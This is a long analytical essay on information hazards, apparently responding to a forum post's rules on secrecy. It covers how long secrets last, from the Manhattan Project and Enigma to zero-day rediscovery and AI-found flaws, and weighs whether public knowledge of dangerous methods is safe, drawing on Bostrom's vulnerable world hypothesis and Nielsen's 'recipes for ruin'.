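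Suppose 1,000 people work in ten compartments of 100. Each compartment knows one essential part of the secret, and five directors know all of it. If each compartment independently has a 10% chance of leaking its part during the project, there is a 65% chance that at least one part leaks and a one in ten billion chance that all ten do. The main danger then comes from the directors. If they are as discreet as everyone else, there is about a 0.5% chance that one of them reveals the whole secret. Without compartments, all 1,005 people would know everything, and the chance of the whole secret leaking would be 65%.

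Under rule 1, this organisation has five holders. But the calculation works only for a secret that its owners can divide. They can divide a design, which has many parts, but the fact that Bletchley Park could read Enigma fits into one sentence, and someone who knew nothing about the codebreakers' methods could have revealed it.

Compartments can also be dangerous. Workers at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee, at first stored material unsafely because nobody had told them what it was. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that Los Alamos had to insist on explaining it to them. Research also suffers if people cannot discuss it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, resisted Groves's wish to separate the scientists there, and they discussed the design as a whole at regular colloquia.

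This helped the scientists finish the bomb, and it meant that a spy did not have to be a director to learn about it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test. Theodore Hall had approached Soviet intelligence in 1944, when he was 19. Neither man knew the other was a spy, so Moscow could check one account against the other. At least two other people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union, and historians identified one of them only in 2019.

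The calculation above assumes that leaks occur at random, but a spy service looks for the people who know most. It also needs only a few willing recruits, however careful their colleagues are.

The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, though American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Secrecy and the size of the task had given the United States a four-year monopoly. The historian David Holloway estimates that without espionage the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, so even perfect security would probably have extended the monopoly by only two or three years.

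Moscow kept secret what its agents had stolen because, like most thieves of military secrets, it wanted to keep its advantage over other countries. The number of governments with the design rose from two, counting Britain, to three. Stolen secrets can still spread further. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the NSA. Criminals soon used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disabled computers around the world. It remains unclear whether the group broke in from outside or had help from an employee.

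### How often outsiders find the same software flaw

The historical cases are too few to estimate a rate of rediscovery, but software flaws are much more numerous. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has had zero days to fix. Governments and criminals collect these flaws to use in attacks, and anyone else who examines the same program may find them too.

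Lillian Ablon's 2017 RAND Corporation report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, analysed 207 exploits (code that makes use of a flaw) from a private research group. The collection covered 2002 to 2016, and Ablon treated it as a stand-in for a government's. She divided the period into intervals and measured the share of the collection's flaws that other people found and made public in each one. The median share was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. For all 14 years as a single interval, the share was 40%.

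Ablon also estimated that a flaw and its exploit survived for 6.9 years on average before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years.

The average life of 6.9 years is much shorter than the 17 years or so that a constant annual risk of 5.7% would imply. But the 5.7% is a median, which is not much affected by a few bad years, and some flaws became public for reasons other than rediscovery, including some that the group itself gave up. The average life is the better guide to how long a flaw will stay secret, while the 5.7% is more useful for judging how much of the danger comes from outsiders.

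*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often two separate parties reported the same flaw. It covered more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Earlier studies had put the rate between 1% and 9%. The paper's first version gave higher figures for the two browsers because it included some duplicates that Google's automatic testing tools had generated, as well as repeated reports from the same person. The revised version removed these.

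The 12.7% is a total, so it cannot be compared directly with Ablon's 5.7% a year. It may also understate how often other people would find a flaw that its finder kept secret, because once the maker fixes a flaw, people have little reason to report it again and the count of duplicates stops. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Some flaws evidently become easy to find at a particular time, perhaps because of a new tool or a change in the code. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other.

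The rates in these programs may have been high because popular software attracts many searchers and companies pay them for reports. But Herr and his colleagues also mention a small sample from the NSA. Of five serious flaws that the Shadow Brokers leaked, somebody else had already found and used one, and the software's maker had fixed it. Herr's team warns against reading much into that 20%, since nobody outside the agency knows how typical the five flaws were.

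Neither study measures secret rediscovery. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out this gap in the RAND figures: critics of government secrecy worry most about adversaries who find a flaw and tell no one, while Ablon counted flaws that became public. Rule 3 has the same gap, because two colleagues may think they are the only holders when five other groups have already made the same discovery and kept quiet.

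### Whether AI tools find the same flaws

Both studies ended before AI systems were good at finding software flaws. Hendrix and Faler write in *Bugmageddon?* (2026) that since Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. The number of flaws publicly disclosed that year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025.

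If searchers find twice as many flaws in the same software, the chance that they find any particular secret flaw should roughly double, from 5.7% a year to about 11%. This estimate is rough because the amount of software keeps growing. AI tools may also be finding flaws that no human would have looked for, which would add to the total without endangering the secrets people already held.

Two comparisons of AI tools seem at first to suggest that rediscovery is rare. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) covers tools that check applications for security problems. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the same versions of three open-source projects. The models produced 446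 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false alarms and other unusable reports. Of these issues, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models and 100 by only one.

But 21 out of 121 is 17%, which is higher than the overall rate in *Taking Stock*. Counting each issue once for every model that found it gives 143 finds, and in 43 of them at least one of the other models had found the same issue. Someone who used one of these models to find a flaw and kept it secret would therefore have had an even higher chance, 30%, that a rival with the other two had found it as well. This was one company's test on three projects, and it counted potential issues, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere.

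Rivals may also use the same model, which should make overlap more likely. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), who maintains the data-transfer software curl, listed duplicate reports among the project's burdens and attributed them to several people running the same tools. Curl is one of the most closely examined programs in the world, so its experience may be unusual.

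None of this evidence provides an annual rate comparable to Ablon's. Software secrets probably end sooner now than they did in her data, given the sharp rise in discoveries and the overlap in Echo's test, but how much sooner is unknown.

### A secret that would have lasted ten days

In October 2026 two AI companies separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in computer science that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions, each involving three variables, can all hold at once. The hypothesis was that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) time in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables. Refuting it requires an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

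*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude research model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. On 26 October, OpenAI announced its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic posted its paper the next day and described the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. If Anthropic had decided to keep the algorithm secret when the model found it, the secret would have lasted ten days, even if no employee had leaked it.

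Independent discovery is much older than AI. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made separately. Public-key cryptography would also belong on that list. The October case is striking because the two discoveries came so close together, after 27 years in which nobody had refuted the hypothesis. The two companies had similar technology, could use the same published research, and were both trying famous open problems. When models reach the necessary ability at about the same time, their discoveries are likely to come close together too.

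One coincidence can't show how often separate groups make the same discovery at about the same time, and people are more likely to remember a double discovery than a problem that only one company solved. But we know about this one only because both companies published. If two laboratories found the same dangerous method in the same fortnight and both kept it secret, neither would know that the other had found it.

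The details spread quickly once the result was public. On 28 October, Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted follow-up proofs meant to be simple. They could work from the companies' papers, but in other cases people have reconstructed a secret from much less information.

### When a hint is enough

Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee in the early 1970s that one bomb design was "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". McPhee published the remark in *The Curve of Binding Energy* in 1974. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen writes that another physicist, Peter Zimmerman, read the interview and worked out a design. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen adds the example of John Aristotle Phillips,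 who produced a design while he was a student at Princeton, and considers both men's designs plausible. Neither could have built a bomb without fissile material, which is the main obstacle.

Taylor revealed that a simple design existed and named some ingredients in broad terms, though he withheld the design itself. People sometimes leave out the ingredients when they tell this story. The remark was useful to a reader mainly because it came from Taylor, so a physicist could be fairly sure that a simple design existed and was worth looking for. Nielsen compares this to folk tales in which saying a demon's true name summons it.

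The hint's contribution is harder to judge. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory had begun an experiment in which young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design within about three years. Phillips and Zimmerman might therefore have succeeded without Taylor, especially as everyone had known since 1945 that atomic bombs worked. His remark probably saved them some searching and gave them a reason to start.

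Efforts to keep a secret can also reveal it. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through Western journals for responses to his work on fission and found that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on the subject, as Szilard had worked to get them to do. Flerov inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project. Moscow had other sources by then, so his letter was not the only cause of the decision to go ahead.

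The history of DES shows that a secret can last even when people know it exists. From the mid-1970s everyone in the field knew that IBM and the NSA were withholding the reasons for parts of the design, and many suspected that the NSA had weakened the cipher on purpose. Outsiders studied it for about 15 years before Biham and Shamir published the explanation. During that time outsiders didn't know what kind of thing they were looking for, whereas Taylor's readers did, and also knew that the answer was simple.

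Nielsen's talk on the risks of technology included a section about particular viruses, which he left out of the published text. Everything in the section was public knowledge, but he saw no good reason to collect such details in one place.

### How common secrets that last for decades are

The atomic bomb design remained an American and British monopoly for four years, although Soviet intelligence had it before the first test. The withheld fission papers and the idea of public-key cryptography stayed secret for about six years, differential cryptanalysis for 16, and the breaking of Enigma for 34. Judging by this small sample, a group may well keep a secret for several years, and occasionally for decades.

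The sample is biased, and probably in both directions. Like Grimes's set of scandals, it omits secrets that have never been revealed. But historians also prefer remarkable cases, and rarely write books about ordinary technical secrets that leaked after six months. Enigma is famous partly because so many people kept quiet for so long.

Ablon could deal with the first problem because her source gave her its whole collection, including the flaws that were still secret. She used a standard method, Kaplan-Meier analysis, which counts each surviving flaw for as long as it has lasted so far instead of leaving it out. Nobody outside a government can do the same for its secrets without the full list. In Ablon's data, a quarter of the flaws stayed secret for more than nine and a half years, even though other people were free to examine the software. Secrets about things that few outsiders are looking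 for should often last longer.

Some secrets are eventually forgotten by everyone. The Byzantine Empire used an incendiary weapon called Greek fire from the seventh century, and restricted knowledge of it so tightly that the knowledge was eventually lost. In 812, Bulgarian forces captured some Greek fire and the equipment for projecting it, but apparently could not use them. Around 2000, US officials found that they no longer knew how to make a classified material for nuclear warheads, because the government had kept few records and almost everyone with the expertise had left. Recovering the process took years.

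The number of people who know a secret is a poor guide to how long it lasts. About 9,000 people kept the Enigma secret for 34 years, while GCHQ's three inventors and their colleagues lost theirs after six years because other mathematicians were interested in the same problem. How long a secret lasts depends more on how many capable outsiders are searching for it, what they already know and whether a rival has recruited someone who knows it.

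AI increases the number of capable searchers, so the older cases probably overstate how long a discovery will stay secret if a model can make it by reasoning or by examining code. They remain a better guide where a rival must also run experiments or build something large. Enough secrets have lasted for decades that rule 3 fails as a forecast for any particular secret, but the holders of a new finding in software or mathematics would be unwise to count on even a few years of secrecy.

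## Whether a danger shrinks when everyone understands it

Some secrets do reach everyone in the end. MadHatter's reason not to fear this is rule 2, that nothing can be all that dangerous if literally everyone knows how it works. The weaker reading of the rule is that a danger everyone understands is small, and the stronger is that it is smaller than it was when only a few people understood it. If the weaker reading is true, publishing does little harm, but it protects people only if the stronger reading is true as well.

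### The bottleneck defence

MadHatter gave familiar examples to support the claim that governments can regulate any bottleneck. Everyone knows what it means, MadHatter wrote, when the local conspiracy theorist buys a lot of a certain fertiliser and tries to rent a van, or when a country without nuclear weapons tries to buy equipment for making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In both cases society monitors the materials instead of restricting the general knowledge.

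Wide knowledge does help people to notice preparations, since a shop assistant who has never heard of fertiliser bombs cannot report a suspicious customer. But although every process has a slowest step, it may not be one that anyone can control. It might be an afternoon's work with things from a supermarket. A government can regulate a bottleneck only if it involves something scarce, or something that honest people can do without or ask permission to buy. The information may also remove the bottleneck. One of Byrnes's examples to MadHatter was an easy way to enrich uranium with car parts for $100 a kilogram. Publishing such a method would end the scarcity that MadHatter was counting on.

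Fertiliser bombs are a fair test, because the public has known about them for decades. One killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. In 2007 Congress ordered a registration scheme for buyers of the fertiliser, ammonium nitrate. At the end of 2020 CISA, the responsible US agency, was still describing sellers' duties in the future tense in its *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program (ANSP)*.

In *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), the European Parliament and Council conceded that existing restrictions on the ingredients of home-made explosives had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring" them. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists attacks with such explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, Parsons Green and Lyon between 2015 and 2019. The 2019 regulation added ammonium nitrate to the restricted list and, as the news service EUbusiness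 reported, required a security check on anyone who wants a licence to buy restricted substances. Even if such restrictions worked completely, terrorists could switch to knives, firearms or vehicles, as the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) warns.

Regulation therefore came late and worked imperfectly. Still, fertiliser bombs are rare and kill at most a few hundred people at a time, so they fit the weaker reading of rule 2. They don't support the stronger reading, because nothing suggests that there would have been more bombings if fewer people had known the method.

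The nuclear bottleneck, MadHatter's strongest example, has held better, and only nine countries have the weapons. But it depends partly on secrecy. Governments kept centrifuge designs secret, which is why Abdul Qadeer Khan had to take them from the Netherlands. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have increased the ability of countries such as India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities. It would have done almost nothing for defence, since a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a bunker.

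### Warning people and equipping them

Byrnes wanted to discuss a case with no scarce ingredient, so he described one under MadHatter's post. A person of high but not extreme intelligence badly wants to create a new strain of a familiar virus that existing vaccines would not stop. This person has a high-school education in biology, six months, $10,000 and the equipment of a community college laboratory. Byrnes put the chance of success at about 0%, based on an interview with a leading specialist. He then asked whether MadHatter would wave a magic wand that raised the chance to 90%, and gave his own answer as "obviously no".

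A published recipe would be dangerous because millions of people have the schooling to follow it, and a government could hardly restrict equipment that every community college owns.

Until then MadHatter had argued that the means of starting a pandemic were already more or less public, since schools teach biology and details of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more transmissible or more deadly, had been available for decades. MadHatter added that people also help diseases spread by refusing vaccines and not washing their hands. Byrnes replied that this treated an act with a vanishingly small chance of starting a pandemic as equivalent to one with a 90% chance.

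Faced with the wand, MadHatter admitted to perhaps having left out something important, and proposed a different wand that would teach every government on Earth to do gain-of-function research. MadHatter's own government would get "first crack at it" for as long as it liked, which MadHatter likened to Oppenheimer's bargain with the American government. This proposal is far from rule 5, because nearly 200 governments would have the knowledge and the public would not. Such an arrangement is unstable according to rule 3 and a bid for advantage according to rule 4.

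Byrnes wanted the public to understand what gain-of-function research involves and why it matters to them, but he strongly opposed enabling millions of people to do it in their garages. MadHatter had cited the 2014 American funding pause as a success for openness, because people learned about alarming experiments and objected, and the government stopped paying for some of them until it had new review rules in 2017. The episode fits Byrnes's position at least as well, because voters could object to the experiments without knowing how to repeat them.

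Biologists have since issued a similar warning about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would all be mirror images of the usual ones. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them and they would spread unchecked. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recounts how many of the researchers working towards mirror life jointly explained the danger in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. Nobody had yet made such an organism, so they could warn their colleagues before there was a complete method to keep secret.

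A warning can sometimes help people find the means to cause harm. Ted Taylor's remark about a simple bomb design led at least two people to look for one. Byrnes's distinction between the warning and the means is easiest to apply to data hazards, where most of the harm comes from the details, and hardest to apply to idea hazards, where an accurate warning may give a capable reader most of what they need.

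Another commenter, noggin-scratcher, made the objection with an example that didn't involve biology. Suppose anyone could use common household items to make a backpack-sized bomb with the force of a million tonnes of TNT. If everyone knew the recipe, governments could start to regulate the ingredients, but these might be everywhere and essential to ordinary life. MadHatter agreed that this "would be a counterexample if it were possible", and hoped that it was not possible in any way that an infopandora knew about.

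That concession reduces rule 2 from a general principle to an empirical guess that no such recipe exists. The remark about infopandoras also suggests that if the recipe did exist, MadHatter would prefer that its discoverer not follow rule 5.

### How many people would try

A simple multiplication shows where the two sides differ:

expected attempts per year = people able × share willing × chance of passing the bottleneck

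The people able are those who know the method and could follow it. The share willing is the fraction of them who would set out to use it in a given year. The last term is the chance that such a person obtains the scarce material, machine or skill, and an attempt counts only if they do. Publication increases the number of people able. MadHatter relies on regulation to keep the chance of obtaining what is scarce low.

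Suppose 1,000 specialists know the method while it is secret, 100 million people could follow it once published, and one person in a million is willing to use it. A strong bottleneck would let through one in 10,000 of those willing, while a very weak one would let through half.

| Bottleneck | Who knows | People able | Willing per year | Chance of passing | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
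| Strong | Specialists | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | One in 10 million years |
| Strong | Everyone | 100 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | One in 100 years |
| Hardly any | Specialists | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 2 | One in 2,000 years |
| Hardly any | Everyone | 100 million | 100 | 1 in 2 | 50 a year |

With the strong bottleneck, there is one attempt a century once everyone has the knowledge, so the weaker reading of rule 2 may be true. The stronger reading is false, because publication has made attempts 100,000 times more frequent. To make them rarer than they were before publication, regulators would have to tighten the bottleneck until fewer than one willing person in a billion got through. With hardly any bottleneck, publication leads to about one attempt a week.

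Publishing a method makes less difference if people would have rediscovered it anyway. If 10 million people would have come across it without publication, publishing it multiplies the number of attempts by only ten.

Whether one attempt a century is tolerable depends on the harm it does. An attempt that kills 200 people means two deaths a year on average, while one that kills a billion means 10 million. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, makes the same comparison with two imaginary technologies. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a biological agent that could kill billions in a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

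The figure of one in a million is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Bostrom argues that it cannot be zero, because in a large enough population somebody will want to cause mass destruction out of hatred, revenge, delusion or greed, or to see what happens. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which Nielsen discusses, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people and injured thousands, far fewer than they intended, so the bottleneck seems to have limited them more than any lack of will.

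The terms also affect one another. Someone who has trained as a virologist for ten years is probably less likely than average to want a catastrophe, and has colleagues who might notice if they did. A simple published method would reach people without that training. Bostrom expects the idea to attract more people after the first attack.

Recent experiments on whether AI helps beginners in biology are relevant to the first and last terms. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems to solve at a computer. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets experts also tried. So the number of people who can understand a technical method is rising even when nobody publishes anything new.

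Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to hands-on laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks that together stood in for making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the AI group tended to get further before failing.

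Lack of practical skill evidently still held people back in mid-2025. But a government cannot license or confiscate skill as it can a chemical, and nine of the 153 participants learned enough in eight weeks without a teacher. A real attacker would also have to find the laboratory and materials that the trial provided. The models in both experiments are more than a year old, so newer ones may well guide a beginner better.

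### Easy nukes

MadHatter's defence needs a bottleneck that somebody can tighten. Bostrom describes a world without one in a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In that world, unlike ours, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb, and Leo Szilard realises this in the 1930s. He tries secrecy first, but few of his fellow physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. The US government might ban nuclear physics, but students would wonder why, and some would work out the reason and tell their friends. Scientists abroad would also discover the method.

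Governments would then try to remove the materials, but civilisation can hardly give up metal, and broken glass would remain for years after a ban. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, many cities would be destroyed, and the survivors would live without electricity and under continuous monitoring, with informants and police raids on private homes.

He agrees with MadHatter that this secret will come out, in his words "sooner or later – probably sooner", but he expects disaster to follow. In his story, everyone learns how the bomb works, and this leads to the destruction of the cities.

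Bostrom then compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true,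 but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

This does not exactly contradict MadHatter's remark that "you can regulate anything if you really want to". Bostrom thinks that extremely effective preventive policing, combined with strong global governance, could protect the world from most black balls. But states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began to prepare an attack. An anarcho-realist who distrusts power would hardly welcome that. If rule 2 is safe only under such a regime, publishing a black ball would lead either to catastrophe or to far more government power than keeping it secret would.

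### Recipes for ruin and degrees of vulnerability

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, defines a "recipe for ruin" as a simple, inexpensive method that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He knows of none today, but thinks people are likely to discover one eventually if research continues under existing institutions.

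Whether a method is a recipe for ruin depends on its surroundings. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. The order of invention matters too, since a missile shield is much more useful if it arrives before many countries have the missiles. Rule 2 can therefore be false of a method now but become true in twenty years, which would be a reason to delay publication. Nielsen also allows for "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any surroundings. His example, which he considers implausible, is a cheap way to create a large black hole on the Earth's surface. The only protection would be to suppress the research that leads to it.

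In his 2026 essay, Nielsen argues that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true. The answer changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction, but humanity was not at risk of extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he thinks, bioengineering had enabled smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

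Fire may be the best example in favour of rule 2. Nielsen uses it to show how a society can make its surroundings safe. Almost everyone knows how to start a fire, and that knowledge helps people to prevent fires and escape from them. But common understanding did not make fire safe by itself, and cities burned for centuries before anyone built the modern system of fire safety. In 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on that system, including fire-resistant materials, detection and compliance with building codes.

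New threats often call for responses across a whole society, and Nielsen observes that these responses "move at the speed of institutional change, not technological change". A recipe can spread around the world in a day, but the American fertiliser scheme was still unfinished in 2020, 13 years after Congress ordered it. At the table's rate of 50 attempts a year, a 13-year delay would mean 650 attempts.

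### Hard and soft information hazards

In a comment under MadHatter's post, Martin Randall distinguishes hard information hazards, which reliably cause catastrophe whatever anyone does to mitigate them, from soft ones, which carry a risk of catastrophe that people can reduce. One of his premises is that if hard information hazards exist, humanity is in effect already extinct without knowing it.

This premise makes disclosure look better. If humanity is doomed whenever a hazard is hard, the holder's choice matters only when the hazard is soft, and then it makes sense to tell someone who can do something about it. Randall adds that nobody can work out alone which kind they have found, and he thinks responsible disclosure "seems favored".

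But a hard hazard causes a catastrophe only if somebody finds it and somebody then uses it or lets it out. Nielsen thinks people will never invent most possible technologies, however long they search, because there are far too many. Which ones they find depends on what they choose to study, and the mirror-life researchers chose to stop their work. Even if the catastrophe were certain in the long run, a secret kept for forty years would benefit the people who lived through those extra years.

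A related argument holds that if an easy catastrophe were possible, it would already have happened, and nobody would be here to discuss it. Nielsen examines a version about ice-nine, the fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. In this version, if water could easily turn into such a substance, it would have done so by chance long ago. He considers this reasonable up to a point, but water molecules can take so many arrangements that random motion would try only an infinitesimal fraction of them in billions of years. Someone who understood water deeply could concentrate on the dangerous arrangements instead of searching at random.

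Nuclear weapons fit that pattern. As far as anyone knows, the Earth had no atomic explosions for four and a half billion years, until physicists set one off less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

Nielsen also sketches a planet whose inhabitants would have no warning. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. Once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could make a little oxygen and an intense spark and set the sand alight. The burning magnesium would break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, and the fire could spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example only needs to be possible in principle. The planet's long history without fire would have been no evidence that it was safe.

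Humanity's survival is therefore good evidence against catastrophes that chance could easily have caused, but weak evidence against those that someone could find only by understanding what to look for. Randall's premise gives too little weight to that search. A hazard that is hard to find may exist without harming anyone, as long as nobody finds it. Nielsen's greatest worry about highly capable AI is that it would find such hazards, perhaps ten or a hundred times faster than people have.

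### When publication helps the defenders

For soft hazards, the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe reason that publication most helps attackers who could not have discovered a method but can apply it, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". Publication adds these people to the first term of the attempts formula. Defenders gain if they did not already know about the danger, an effective remedy exists and they can distribute it cheaply.

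Software flaws do well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers might also have found the flaw anyway. A new biological virus can do much worse, because scientists may be unable to make a vaccine, and they still have none for HIV. Locks fall in between. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

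Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about AI research after OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. They thought that researchers who favoured immediate publication had taken their confidence in it from computer security without checking that it applied to AI. MadHatter did much the same in proposing the security industry's 90-day disclosure period for a pandemic recipe. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They argue that a researcher should ask what the whole field should do, because if everyone relies on that excuse, the field will publish everything.

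Even with software, publishing attack code too early helps attackers. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a study with Kenna Security, covers nearly 500 organisations. When somebody released working attack code before a patch existed, attacks began 98 days earlier on average, and organisations did not fix the flaw any sooner. Flaws with public attack code were also exploited nearly 15 times as much as others, although part of that gap may arise because researchers write code for the flaws that attackers most want.

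None of this counts against publishing a flaw once a patch is ready, which is the aim of responsible disclosure. But a patch protects only those who install it. Organisations took about 22 days to fix half the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products, and more than 900 days to fix half of those in their SAP and Linux products.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for responsible disclosure to work. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the maker must patch it before outsiders rediscover it, and users must install the patch before attackers can use it to work out an exploit. AI undermines all three. Different people can now use AI to find the same flaw cheaply, and the time from patch to working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

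They also model the contest as a game. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only to find the flaw, build an attack and use it. If both sides receive the same improved AI model at the same time, the attacker still has fewer steps to complete, and the defender can end up worse off than before. The defender gains from having the new model first. The game assumes an attacker who cares only about damage, so its results are not forecasts. Mozilla, which had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

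The game is about AI models, but the same reasoning applies to a dangerous finding. When everyone knows something, nobody has a head start, and the side with less work to do usually wins. This is a serious problem for the stronger reading of rule 2.

A head start also helps defenders only if they use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, a constraint that attackers do not face.

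Rule 2 is closest to the truth for an ordinary flaw in software that updates itself, provided that attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway and the patch reaches users first. It can fail for other software, as in another of Byrnes's examples, a flaw that nobody can patch in embedded software used by hospitals and electricity grids. Telling everyone about that flaw would add attackers without giving the hospitals a remedy. The people who most need to know are the few who could replace or disconnect the equipment.

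## Whether secrecy among a few protects anyone else

Warning only the people who can replace or disconnect a faulty machine means keeping its flaw secret among a few. According to rule 4, this makes nobody safer and is "basically just a power play", in which the people who know the secret try to get ahead before everyone else finds out. MadHatter applies this to any group of more than one, so it covers two worried colleagues and an intelligence agency equally.

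### What happens to rule 4 if rule 2 or rule 3 fails

Suppose rule 3 is true and rule 2 is false, so that the secret is bound to reach everyone and will be dangerous when it does. In the earlier example of a method with hardly any bottleneck, publication led to about 50 attempts a year. If leaks and rediscovery together give the secret a 10% chance of ending each year, it will last ten years on average. Keeping it therefore prevents about 500 attempts, even if the holders are vain or ambitious and everyone learns the method in the end.

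If rule 2 is true and rule 3 is false, secrecy prevents little harm, and the people who know the secret may keep their advantage permanently. This makes the complaint about power stronger than in MadHatter's version, where the advantage is temporary.

Rule 4 does not follow even if both rules are true. MadHatter thinks universal knowledge is safe because governments can control a bottleneck, but they need time to do that, so a delay that gives them time protects people. MadHatter also argues in a comment that stopping someone who means to misuse an infohazard takes a stronger and more suspicious coalition of states with the same knowledge. Unless the public also has that knowledge, the coalition holds a secret that makes other people safer.

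Rule 4 justifies only suspicion, because people who keep a secret often benefit from it and outsiders can rarely tell whether the secrecy protects anyone else.

### Proving that a secret exists

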